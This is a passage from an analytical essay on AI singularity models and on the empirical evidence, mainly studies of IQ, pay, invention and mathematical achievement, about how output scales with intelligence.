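Whether a singularity occurs depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, and nobody will ever have data on that. Economists summarise a function like f by its elasticity, the percentage by which the growth rate rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2 until capability has grown a millionfold and 1 from then on, there is no singularity, but if it is 1 until then and 1.01 for ever after, there is one. In both cases, extrapolating from measurements over the first millionfold gain would give the wrong answer.

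Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. This pattern fits a power-law model approaching a singularity, but it also fits growth that never reaches infinity. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year and three-trillion-fold in two.

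Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) rely on the elasticity more heavily in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They propose that AI operators define capability by a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks, estimate the elasticity from logged data, and use the result to certify that the system is safe or to trigger a shutdown. They also state that any order-preserving rescaling of the errors on individual benchmarks leaves the elasticity unchanged. Replacing I with ln I is a counterexample, since with a single benchmark it lowers the elasticity from 1 to 0. Their guarantees based on physical limits, such as a cap on a data centre's power, don't depend on this claim, but a certificate based only on the measured elasticity would.

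The growth curve alone doesn't show the mechanism either. Burtsev points out that rapid progress can come from more chips and more people without any self-amplifying feedback, and that self-amplification can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Telling these cases apart would require estimating, over several development cycles, how much each improvement in AI speeds up later research and how fast that research is getting harder.

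Generation time is easier to observe than either of those. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers. The reports would show how quickly improvements were compounding and whether cycle times were still falling, though shortening cycles wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming.

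## Test scores, job performance and pay among workers

Psychologists and economists have followed samples of up to several hundred thousand people to see how grades, job ratings and pay change as test scores rise. These studies provide evidence about the output function, P, mostly between IQ 70 and IQ 130, a range that includes about 95 per cent of people. They provide no evidence about the cost function, C, because they do not examine attempts to build a more intelligent mind. Grades, ratings and pay are also proxies for useful work, and a proxy with a compressed scale can straighten or flatten a curve, just as rescaling IQ can.

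### Job performance

Researchers usually look for a bend by fitting a straight line, adding a curved term such as the square of the test score, and checking whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. Coward and Sackett (1990) did this for 174 studies that compared workers' scores on a US government aptitude test with ratings of their job performance, and found about as many bends as chance would produce. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, put the share of such studies with a nonlinear relation at 5 to 6 per cent. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would flag about that share even if every relation were straight.

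Small samples contain few very high scorers, so this method can easily miss a bend at the top. In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) used four large data sets to test the "good-enough hypothesis" that ability helps only up to some threshold. Performance rose with ability throughout the range in all four, and the relation was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom. This suggests mildly increasing returns. Measures with an upper limit, like grades and ratings, would tend to hide such a bend.

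Supervisors' ratings are a particularly poor guide to the shape of the relationship between ability and output. Suppose four programmers with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 finish one, two, four and eight features a month, and their supervisor rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5. Ratings rise in a straight line with IQ, while output doubles at every step. If the supervisor gave both of the best programmers a 5, the benefit of ability would seem to stop at IQ 130. Coward and Sackett's straight lines are therefore compatible with output that curves steeply upward.

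In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) compared how much output varies among workers in the same job. The standard deviation was about 19 per cent of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs had considerably larger spreads. If output follows a bell curve, a worker at the 99th percentile produces 1.4 times the average in a low-complexity job and 2.1 times the average in a high-complexity one.

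Ability accounts for only part of that spread. If output rises linearly with ability, a worker one standard deviation above average in ability will on average exceed the job's mean output by the correlation between ability and output times the standard deviation of output. For decades personnel psychologists put the correlation between general ability and job performance at about 0.51. Researchers had adjusted that figure upward because employers hire mostly high scorers, so the workers in a study differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the measured correlation.

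Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that earlier researchers had often scaled up the correlation between test scores and job performance too far. They estimate a correlation of 0.31 for general ability. Some psychologists argue that the revision relies on too many subjective decisions and corrects too little. The table applies both correlations to Hunter and colleagues' spreads. It assumes that the correlation is the same at every level of job complexity and holds for output as well as for ratings.

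| Job complexity | Standard deviation of output | Extra output per 15 IQ points, correlation 0.51 | Extra output per 15 IQ points, correlation 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| Medium | 32% | 16% | 10% |
| High | 48% | 24% | 15% |

A lower correlation makes the line flatter but does not affect whether it curves. The differences between the rows matter more for curvature. Each row assumes a straight line within a job, but the line is two and a half times as steep in complex jobs as in simple ones. If abler people move into more complex work, output across the economy will curve upward with ability even though it rises in a straight line within every job. A mind that does AI research stays in one very complex job, so the steepness of the bottom row is more relevant to it than the curve across jobs.

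Some tasks may also be impossible below a certain level of ability, which would make output sharply superlinear. Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024), in *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, looked for such a threshold among mathematics and physics majors at American colleges. An earlier study at a single university had found that nobody who scored below about 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admission test marked from 200 to 800, had averaged better than 3.5 out of 4 in either subject. In the new study, two of the 628 mathematics majors (0.3 per cent) and nine of the 526 physics majors (1.7 per cent) had scored below that level and still averaged better than 3.5. The researchers call these numbers negligible and conclude that a score of 600 is "virtually" necessary for such an average.

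Those percentages are shares of all the students in each major, most of whom scored well above 600. Judging from the average and spread of the scores, only about 45 physics students scored below 600, and roughly one in five of those students got the high grades. Scoring below 600 is a handicap in physics, but 600 is nowhere near a threshold. In mathematics the figure is about one in 25, which fits the idea of a threshold better.

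### Life outcomes

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether ability stops helping, or starts to hurt, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They found no threshold and no downside to high ability. They combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, who took ability tests when young, and compared linear with nonlinear effects on education, occupation, health and social life. A linear model was the better description in nearly every case, and it explained on average between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Nonlinear terms explained on average another 0.1 per cent, and where they improved the fit, the result usually failed to repeat in another cohort or a later survey.

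This is good evidence against a plateau within the human range, but weaker evidence against an upward curve. Suppose an outcome rises by 1 per cent with every IQ point, which is exponential growth, and its standard deviation across people is half its average. A straight line would then explain about 9 per cent of the differences between people, and the curve would explain only about 0.1 percentage points more. Brown and colleagues treat an average gain of that size as practically insignificant, yet the curve is 1.8 times as steep at IQ 130 as at IQ 70. The gain is small because most people are near the middle, where a gentle curve and its best straight line almost coincide. In a sample of 48,558 people, only about 65 would score above 145.

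In Gladstone and Barrett's study, the answer depends heavily on the outcome. The researchers used the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in a single week of 1970. They derived a general ability score from eight tests that cohort members took at age 10, and 5,858 members had the necessary data on their finances at 46. For each outcome, they started with a cubic curve, then dropped the cubed and squared terms in turn if they were not statistically significant.

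Debt rose and then fell with test scores, peaking at £5,866, excluding mortgages, among people about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The predicted chance of having credit-card or store-card debt followed a similar pattern, at 24 per cent for people two standard deviations below the mean, 41 per cent at the mean and 34 per cent at two above. Neither outcome is much use for estimating P. People with low scores may owe little because banks won't lend to them, which has nothing to do with how much work they get done.

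Savings curved upward. The fitted equation gives these amounts at age 46:

| Ability at age 10, in standard deviations from the mean | Predicted savings |
|---|---|
| −2 | £17,500 |
| −1 | £20,300 |
| 0 | £30,300 |
| +1 | £47,400 |
| +2 | £71,500 |

Savings rise by more pounds with each step up in ability than with the step before. The last three steps, which start at one standard deviation below the mean, each bring an increase of about 50 per cent, so the curve is close to exponential over that range. However, ability explains less than 2 per cent of the differences in savings, and the squared term that makes the curve bend upward was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for family background and adult income.

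Two things weaken that last result. Controlling for income removes one of the main ways ability could lead to savings, so the adjusted curve no longer describes the full effect of ability. The adjusted estimate also comes from 3,894 people instead of 5,341, because many lacked the extra data. The squared term shrank by about a third but remained positive (p = .078). Savings may well curve upward with ability, though they also depend on inheritance, patience and the stock market.

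### Ability among the highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to show the opposite, that ability stops rising with pay among high earners. The researchers linked the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also plateaued with occupational prestige, though less strongly. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme success "is more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

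The Swedish study asks how able people are at each level of pay. The output function concerns the reverse, how much people produce at each level of ability, and one curve can be flat while the other is steep. Take 10,000 imaginary workers who earn €40,000, €100,000 or €200,000:

| Ability | Workers | Earn €40,000 | Earn €100,000 | Earn €200,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9,000 | 8,730 | 180 | 90 | €42,800 |
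| Bright | 900 | 765 | 90 | 45 | €54,000 |
| Brilliant | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | €96,000 |

People earning €200,000 have the same average ability as people earning €100,000, because both groups contain the three kinds of worker in the same proportions. Among high earners alone, average ability therefore levels off as pay rises. Across all workers, however, average pay rises with ability, and rises faster at the top of the ability range. A brilliant worker is twenty times as likely as an average one to earn €200,000, though average workers hold more than half of those jobs because there are many more of them.

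Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu worked out a more general form of this in 2012. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post on the Swedish study, explains their two models. In one, random noise affects each person's performance. In the other, an early success makes the next success more likely. If either effect is strong enough, the best performers are on average less skilled than those a little below them, because moderately skilled people far outnumber exceptional ones and some of them get very lucky. More skill still leads to better performance in these models.

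Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* accepts the distinction but argues that it can't explain everything. If ability above IQ 115 raised pay a great deal, high scorers would be common enough among top earners to pull their average above 115. This is a fair objection to very steep returns, and the Swedish figures do limit how strongly ability can distinguish a man earning €60,000 from one earning €200,000. But the limit depends on how much luck affects high pay, which can't be determined from the average score at each pay level.

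### Finland and Norway

The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts. Its main sample was 336,000 men born between 1962 and 1974, whose earnings were measured at ages 35 to 45, as in Sweden. Below the top tenth of earners, the relation between ability and earnings was very similar in the two countries. Within the top tenth, average ability in Finland kept rising with earnings, and rose faster towards the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test score at about the 60th percentile. The average was at the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and at the 80th for men in the top 1 per cent.

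Terviö also measured earnings at each level of ability, which is the comparison needed here. The average earnings percentile rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, and slightly more steeply above that. The steepening was more pronounced when earnings were measured in euros. The Finnish wage data replace each year's top 1 per cent of wages with the median of that group, which would tend to flatten the relation at the top, so the true curve could be steeper there.

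Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same shape in Norway. Their paper covers more than 350,000 men in each of the two countries. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above the median earner, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. The relation was steepest at the top both for ability given earnings and for earnings given ability.

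Measuring in percentiles produces some of the steepening at the top even without increasing returns. Going from the 98th to the 99th percentile of test scores takes about four IQ points, while going from the 50th to the 51st takes less than half a point. Suppose that pay, on some suitable scale such as its logarithm, follows a bell curve and has a straight-line relation with ability, with a correlation of 0.375. The top 1 per cent of earners would then score on average one standard deviation above the median earner, as they do in Finland and Norway. The average test percentile would rise by about 5 points between the 80th and 90th percentiles of pay, and by another 13 between there and the top 1 per cent, compared with 8 and 12 in Finland.

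So on this scale, the Finnish curve is no steeper at the top than a straight line, but it does not level off. If the suitable scale is the logarithm of pay, the curve also fits a constant percentage gain in pay for each IQ point, which would mean that each point adds more euros than the one before.

Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between Sweden and its neighbours. Persistent Ruminator suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers, but the two studies measured earnings at the same ages. Terviö suggests that the countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, which would matter most for top-earning business owners. He also suggests that future top earners in Sweden may have put less effort into the test, though it is hard to see why the same would not have happened in Finland.

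The Swedish sample is also much smaller than the Finnish one. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the sample selection, which reduced 670,203 men entering the labour market to 59,387, and points out that this leaves only about 590 men in the top 1 per cent. The Finnish sample has more than 3,000 in each percentile. Small numbers could explain the slight dip at the very top, but they could hardly explain a plateau across the whole top tenth, which has about 5,900 men.

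Both militaries summarise the test on a nine-point scale. On the standard definition, everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or about IQ 126, gets a 9. This ceiling can't have caused the Swedish plateau, which is well below the maximum score. But men with IQs of 130 and 160 get the same score in the Swedish data. Terviö's finer-grained scores gave almost the same curve as the nine-point scale, at least when averaged within each percentile of earners.

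### Pay as a measure of output

Pay understates output when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. An engineer who publishes a faster algorithm earns a salary, but the algorithm saves time for everyone who runs it. If more able people produce more of these spillovers, as seems likely in invention and science, then output curves upward with ability more than pay does.

Pay can overstate output too. Luck raises some people's pay without raising what they produce. In a rank contest, such as a competition for one senior post, a candidate who is 1 per cent better than the runner-up may earn twice the salary. If abler people win more of these contests, pay will rise more steeply than output at the top. This could partly explain why the rise in pay with ability, measured in euros, steepens in Finland.

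Whole industries can also pay more than the work requires. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg used Swedish data on ability to study the rapid growth of finance wages. They found no improvement in the talent of finance workers, on average or at the top, and no sign that changing returns to talent could explain the growing wage premium. They conclude that the workers were capturing a growing share of rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere.

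Estimates of the return to ability also vary with what researchers hold constant. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* (Marks, 2023) cites a comparison of two American cohorts, born around 1960 and in the early 1980s. With parents' education and income, schooling and occupation held constant, an extra standard deviation of ability was associated with 11 per cent more income in the older cohort and 21 per cent more in the younger, or about 0.7 and 1.3 per cent per IQ point. Ability also helps people get more schooling and better jobs, so these figures leave out much of its effect. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) measured ability at age 10 and found that most of its effect on earnings ran through education.

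These estimates come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of income. This means pay rises by a constant percentage with each point, which is exponential growth. A "linear" effect of ability on log income therefore implies superlinear pay. Over the human range, the difference between linear and exponential growth hardly matters. The table compares output that rises by 1 per cent of its IQ-100 level for each point with output that compounds at 1 per cent a point.

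| IQ | Straight line | 1 per cent compounded |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 115 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 130 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 19.8 |

The straight line and the compounded curve never differ by more than five percentage points between IQs of 70 and 130, which is far less than the uncertainty about how well pay measures output. But in the self-improvement model, if each gain in intelligence takes the same amount of work, the straight line gives exponential growth and the compounded curve gives a singularity. We therefore can't tell from even very large samples of workers which of these the output function would produce above the human range, where it is also unclear how to space IQ points.

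### Comparisons between countries

Differences between countries might capture the spillovers that an individual's pay leaves out. In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) studied the wages of immigrants to the United States. Each additional point of average IQ in an immigrant's home country was associated with about 1 per cent higher wages, similar to the results of studies of individuals. Between countries, each additional point is associated with a difference in income per person several times as large. Jones and Schneider calculated that the effect of ability on individual wages accounts for only about a sixth of global inequality in the logarithm of income.

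One explanation for the gap is that people in more able populations make each other more productive, by working together better, choosing better policies or producing more ideas for others to use. But much of the gap may have other causes. Countries with secure property rights, peace and good public health tend to have both higher incomes and higher test scores. Higher incomes also raise test scores, because rich countries can afford better schools and nutrition.

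The national IQ figures are disputed. The best-known compilation, begun by the psychologist Richard Lynn, uses small or unrepresentative samples for many poor countries and fills some gaps with estimates from neighbouring countries. Critics have argued that its choice of samples makes average scores in sub-Saharan Africa too low. Such errors especially weaken claims about curvature, because changing the scores of a few poor countries can change how much the fitted line curves.

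In *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity*, Coyle and colleagues measured ability with international student assessments such as PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in many countries. They compared the scores with scientific achievement, economic competitiveness and gross domestic product. The effect of ability on all three was larger at higher levels of ability. They see this as support for "cognitive capitalism" theory, which predicts that productivity rises increasingly fast with ability.

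PISA gives the same test to sampled students in every country, but it misses teenagers who have left school, who are more common in poorer countries. It also doesn't separate the effects of ability from those of institutions or show the direction of causation. The curve could bend upward even if ability alone had a linear effect, because good institutions may matter more in countries with skilled workers.

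Whatever its cause, a curve fitted to countries describes what happens when millions of people become more able together. Within a country, a worker who gains 15 points still has the same colleagues. The curve for countries is therefore closer to the case of an AI system made up of many copies, each working with others as capable as itself, than to P(I) for a single mind.

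## Inventors, scientists and mathematicians

AI research has little in common with most of the jobs in large military or cohort samples. Its problems are open-ended, a few results matter far more than the rest, and most of its researchers are near the top of the ability range. The closest human evidence comes from studies that follow very able people for decades and count their patents, papers and prizes. These counts are evidence about the output function, P, but not about the cost function, C.

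### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creative work only up to a certain level, which psychologists usually place at an IQ of about 120. Above that, achievement depends on persistence, originality and luck. The psychologist J. P. Guilford popularised the idea in the mid-twentieth century. If it were true of AI research, P would be nearly flat above IQ 120, and making researchers above that level smarter would barely speed up their work.

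The best-known anecdote for the idea that the very highest test scores add little to success in science comes from Lewis Terman, who began following Californian children with very high IQs in the 1920s. He tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low, but both went on to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, blame the heavily verbal test and think a test of mathematical reasoning would have picked out both boys. Seventy-nine researchers and university administrators supported the idea in a 2005 letter in *Science*, saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful careers in science.

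Wai and Brown (2021) review the research in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* and find little support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and a random sample of 300 people contains only about three from the top 1 per cent. The threshold's level also varied between studies, and Guilford himself couldn't confirm it. Larger studies mostly found none.

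Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, say a fair study would need an ability test hard enough to separate people within the top 1 per cent, a large sample, counts of several kinds of rare achievement, and enough years for people to produce them.

### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, meets those conditions. It covers more than 5,000 people, most of whom joined at about 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish among such children because most get nearly everything right, so Stanley gave them the SAT, which is meant for students four or five years older. On the mathematics part, a score of 390 at that age put a child in the top 1 in 100, 500 in the top 1 in 200 and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

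Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 people in the top 1 per cent of ability for twenty years. The quarter with the highest mathematics scores (average 620) had more doctorates, higher incomes, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities than the quarter with the lowest scores (average 455). Everyone in the comparison was well above IQ 120, so these achievements cannot have an ability threshold at that level.

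Lubinski and Kell (2018), in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students with Intellectual Gifts*, compare 2,329 participants by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. The outcomes were doctorates, scientific publications, literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5 per cent. Depending on the outcome, the odds were between 2.3 and 5 times as high in the top quarter of scorers as in the bottom quarter. If 2 per cent of the bottom quarter held a patent, for example, odds five times as high would mean that about 9 per cent of the top quarter did.

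These comparisons show that ability keeps mattering, but they are weak evidence on whether its effect grows. The four quarters had average combined scores of 858, 966, 1,056 and 1,231, so the last gap is 175 points, while the first two are 108 and 90. If an achievement rose linearly with test scores, a chart with evenly spaced quarters would still show it rising more steeply at the end.

A high score might also help indirectly, because able children get into better universities, which produce more scientists. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, therefore compared people with the same level of degree. They studied 1,586 members of the top 1 per cent, whose highest degree was a bachelor's for 580, a master's for 472 and a doctorate for 534. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores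 before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific paper.

A referee of that study wondered whether the quality of participants' graduate schools could explain the result. Lubinski and Kell report that the researchers then split the participants with higher degrees into 240 who had attended one of the top 15 graduate schools and 766 who had not. Those with the highest early scores did better in both groups. This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to credentials, though students at the same graduate school may have had very different teachers before they got there.

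Interests matter as well. Lubinski and Benbow compared participants from the top 1 in 10,000 with students recruited from America's best graduate programmes in science, mathematics and engineering. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 per cent of the graduate students held a patent, against 14.5 per cent of the people who had qualified as children on one very high score. Leaving out those who had qualified only on the verbal test raised the second figure to 19.0 per cent. Having chosen engineering and got into a leading department predicted a patent better than having been a one-in-10,000 child.

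About 1 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate, by Lubinski and Benbow's count. By age 33, around 25 per cent of the study's top-1-in-100 group had one, as did half of the top-1-in-10,000 group, who had scored at least 700 on the mathematics test. The proportional return therefore falls sharply, from a 25-fold gain to a twofold one. Some slowing was inevitable, though, because a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A doctorate also qualifies someone to do research without measuring how much they do.

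Tenure rates show a similar pattern, with less of a ceiling. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science by a statistician who took part in the study as an 11-year-old, quotes the results for two of the less selective groups after four decades. Of these, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. In the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5 per cent had tenure at about age 38, and some of the others would have got it later.

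Lubinski and Benbow compare Stanley's study with a separate group of 259 people, whom Duke University identified using the same one-in-10,000 cut-off. In the Duke group, 4.3 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university and 9 per cent held a patent, compared with 7.5 and 15 per cent in Stanley's. However, more of the Duke group had published a peer-reviewed paper (39 per cent against 24). Such wide gaps between groups with equally extreme scores suggest that things other than ability could matter a lot, as does the fact that 85 per cent of Stanley's group held no patent. The signatories of the *Science* letter had written that "too many other factors are involved", and they were right that other factors matter.

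### Finnish inventors

The precocious-youth studies cover only the top 1 per cent, so they can't show the whole curve. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) covers nearly all of it, using linked tax and census records, European Patent Office applications and military test results for 352,668 Finnish men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 were inventors. The IQ scores came from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that the men took at about age 20.

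The chance of becoming an inventor rose with IQ, and rose faster towards the top, a pattern the economists call "increasing and convex". Men with the highest IQs were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men in the middle of the distribution. This seems to be direct evidence for superlinear returns in the kind of work that matters most here.

Their horizontal axis, however, shows percentiles of IQ, which can make a linear relationship curve upward, as with earnings in Finland and Norway. Suppose that 1 per cent of men with an IQ of 100 become inventors and that each further point adds a tenth of a percentage point. At IQ 140, about the average for the top 1 per cent, the rate is 5 per cent, which is five times as high even though the rate rises linearly with IQ.

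Aghion and colleagues ran a regression with men in the fourth tenth of the IQ distribution as the baseline, holding parents' income, occupation and education constant. Men between the 91st and 95th percentiles were 2.4 percentage points more likely to invent than the baseline group, and men in the top 5 per cent were 3.5 points more likely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the three groups have average IQs of about 94, 122 and 131. The chance of inventing then rises by roughly 0.086 percentage points per IQ point between 94 and 122, and by roughly 0.125 between 122 and 131.

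The curve is about 45 per cent steeper near the top, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could well be due to chance. Over the full range, the curve has to bend upward somewhere, because a straight line as steep as the upper part would fall below zero in the lower half of the distribution, and a probability can't be negative. The Finnish data therefore rule out a plateau at IQ 120 and fit a mild upward curve, but a straight line would also fit above the average.

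IQ mattered more for inventing than for other demanding careers. *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, a VoxEU summary by the economists who did the study, estimates that there would be 183 per cent more inventors if every man were in the top tenth for IQ. The number of doctors would rise by 86 per cent, and the number of lawyers would not rise at all. The effect of IQ on inventing also held among brothers close in age, who share a home and parents, so family background can't account for all of it.

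Estimates of how much IQ explains who becomes an inventor depend on what else is in the model. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the finding that IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation the model explains, and parents' education for 16 per cent. The model may leave most of the difference between inventors and other men unexplained. An earlier draft of the study, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), included each man's own education, which accounted for 81.7 per cent of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for only 16.8 per cent.

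Both splits are valid. As in the studies of pay, holding education constant leaves out the part of IQ's effect that comes through schooling. The distinction matters for estimating P because, if intelligence raises output mainly by getting people into long courses of study, a more intelligent AI that has already had the same training as its predecessor would not gain the same advantage.

Opportunity also affects how steeply inventing rises with IQ. According to VoxEU, having one of the richest fathers instead of one of the poorest would raise a boy's chance of inventing more than three times as much if he had a top IQ as if he had an average one. *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, a later study of 1.45 million Finns by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, used the distance between parents' homes and the nearest university to separate the effect of parents' education from other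 family advantages, and found a large effect. Part of the rise in inventing with IQ therefore depends on able people having good support.

### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé traced an even more select group, about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends its best school students, who attempt six very hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. The scores separate people whom an ordinary IQ test would place together at the top.

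Each additional point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications in mathematics and 4.5 per cent more citations. On average, a contestant who scored 35 would produce about 1.6 times as many papers as one who scored 17, and receive 2.2 times as many citations. Citations rise faster than papers, so the stronger contestants' papers also seem to be more influential. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

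This is among the strongest evidence against a threshold, but it is weaker evidence on curvature. Agarwal and Gaulé fitted an equation that assumes a constant percentage gain per point, as studies of the logarithm of pay do. Olympiad points also can't be converted into IQ points. The organisers choose problems that spread contestants out, and a harder or easier exam would space the same students differently.

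Contestants from low-income countries published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries, and many never became mathematicians. At the rates above, the gaps in papers and citations are equivalent to 16 to 19 Olympiad points, roughly the difference between a gold medal and a bronze.

### Shockley's multiplied skills

A few researchers produce far more than the rest. In the Duke group, about two dozen people held patents, and one of them held 43. William Shockley, whom Terman rejected as a boy and who later co-invented the transistor, counted the publications of scientists at large laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. He reported in 1957 that the logarithm of their output roughly followed a bell curve. Output was therefore roughly lognormal, with many people producing a little and a few producing a great deal.

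Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities in sequence. A scientist must find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. If output depends on the product of these eight abilities, small advantages multiply. Someone who is 25 per cent better at every step produces

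1.25⁸ ≈ 6

times as much. In Shockley's own example, someone 50 per cent better at each step produces about 25 times as much. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many separate influences tends towards a bell curve, which is how the lognormal shape arises.

How rare it is to be 25 per cent better than average in all eight abilities depends on how closely the abilities are related. Suppose one person in six has at least that advantage in any given ability. If the abilities were independent, about one person in 1.7 million would have it in all eight. If they all reflected a single talent, one person in six would. Actual abilities fall somewhere in between, and the closer they are to a single talent, the more that talent is worth.

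In the model, returns to intelligence depend on how many steps intelligence affects. If skill at every step rises in proportion to intelligence I, output rises as I⁸, which is steeply superlinear. If intelligence affects only the first three steps, and the rest depend on character or habit, output rises as I³. If it affects only one step, output is linear. Shockley's data can't distinguish these cases because he didn't relate publications to test scores.

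It also matters whether a step can keep improving. A scientist who works twice as fast can in principle double their speed again, but the chance of getting a step right cannot exceed 100 per cent. A scientist who succeeds at each of the eight steps 80 per cent of the time completes about one attempt in six. Raising each step to 100 per cent is a 25 per cent improvement and gives the same sixfold gain as before, but no further gain is then possible. Over the human range, a sixfold advantage from this mechanism would look the same as one from a mechanism with no limit.

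Steve Newman, a software engineer, describes a related kind of compounding in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*. A programmer breaks a project into smaller tasks and then carries them out. A weaker programmer might plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. A large project has many layers of planning. If each layer doubles the work, three layers take eight times as much work and ten layers take about a thousand times as much.

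The losses compound only if the same person, or equally weak people, are responsible for every layer. A good planner with slow assistants loses only one factor of two. Newman also mentions a case that is awkward for the argument, because it suggests that someone quick enough at each step may not need the better plan. A well-known puzzle asks how far a fly travels back and forth between two approaching bicycles before they meet. One can add up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, or notice that the bicycles meet in an hour and multiply the fly's speed by that. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly gave the right answer at once and, when his questioner assumed he had spotted the short cut, said he had summed the series.

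Newman's claim is about difficult, novel projects. He notes that an assembly-line worker can't move faster than the line, however clever they are. He thinks some of the work in AI research is similar, because training a large model takes time and hardware that insight can't eliminate.

### Star performers

The management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in *The Best and the Rest* (2012) that in many fields output is typically very unequal, with a small elite accounting for much of it. They collected 198 samples covering more than 630,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 94 per cent of the samples, a power law, which has a long tail of extreme performers, fitted the data better than a bell curve.

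James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measures had produced much of this pattern. A count of papers in leading journals leaves out everyone who has never published in one, and award nominations ignore differences among people who aren't nominated. Such measures show only the upper tail of performance, and even in a bell curve the upper tail has many people near the cut-off and very few far above it. When researchers measured everyone in a job over the same period and across the whole range of performance, the results were much closer to a bell curve.

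The reply weakens the claim that most work is like this, but it is less persuasive for inventions and major discoveries, where people care about the upper tail. Even if the long tail is real, it only describes how output differs between people, and intelligence may explain a small part of that difference.

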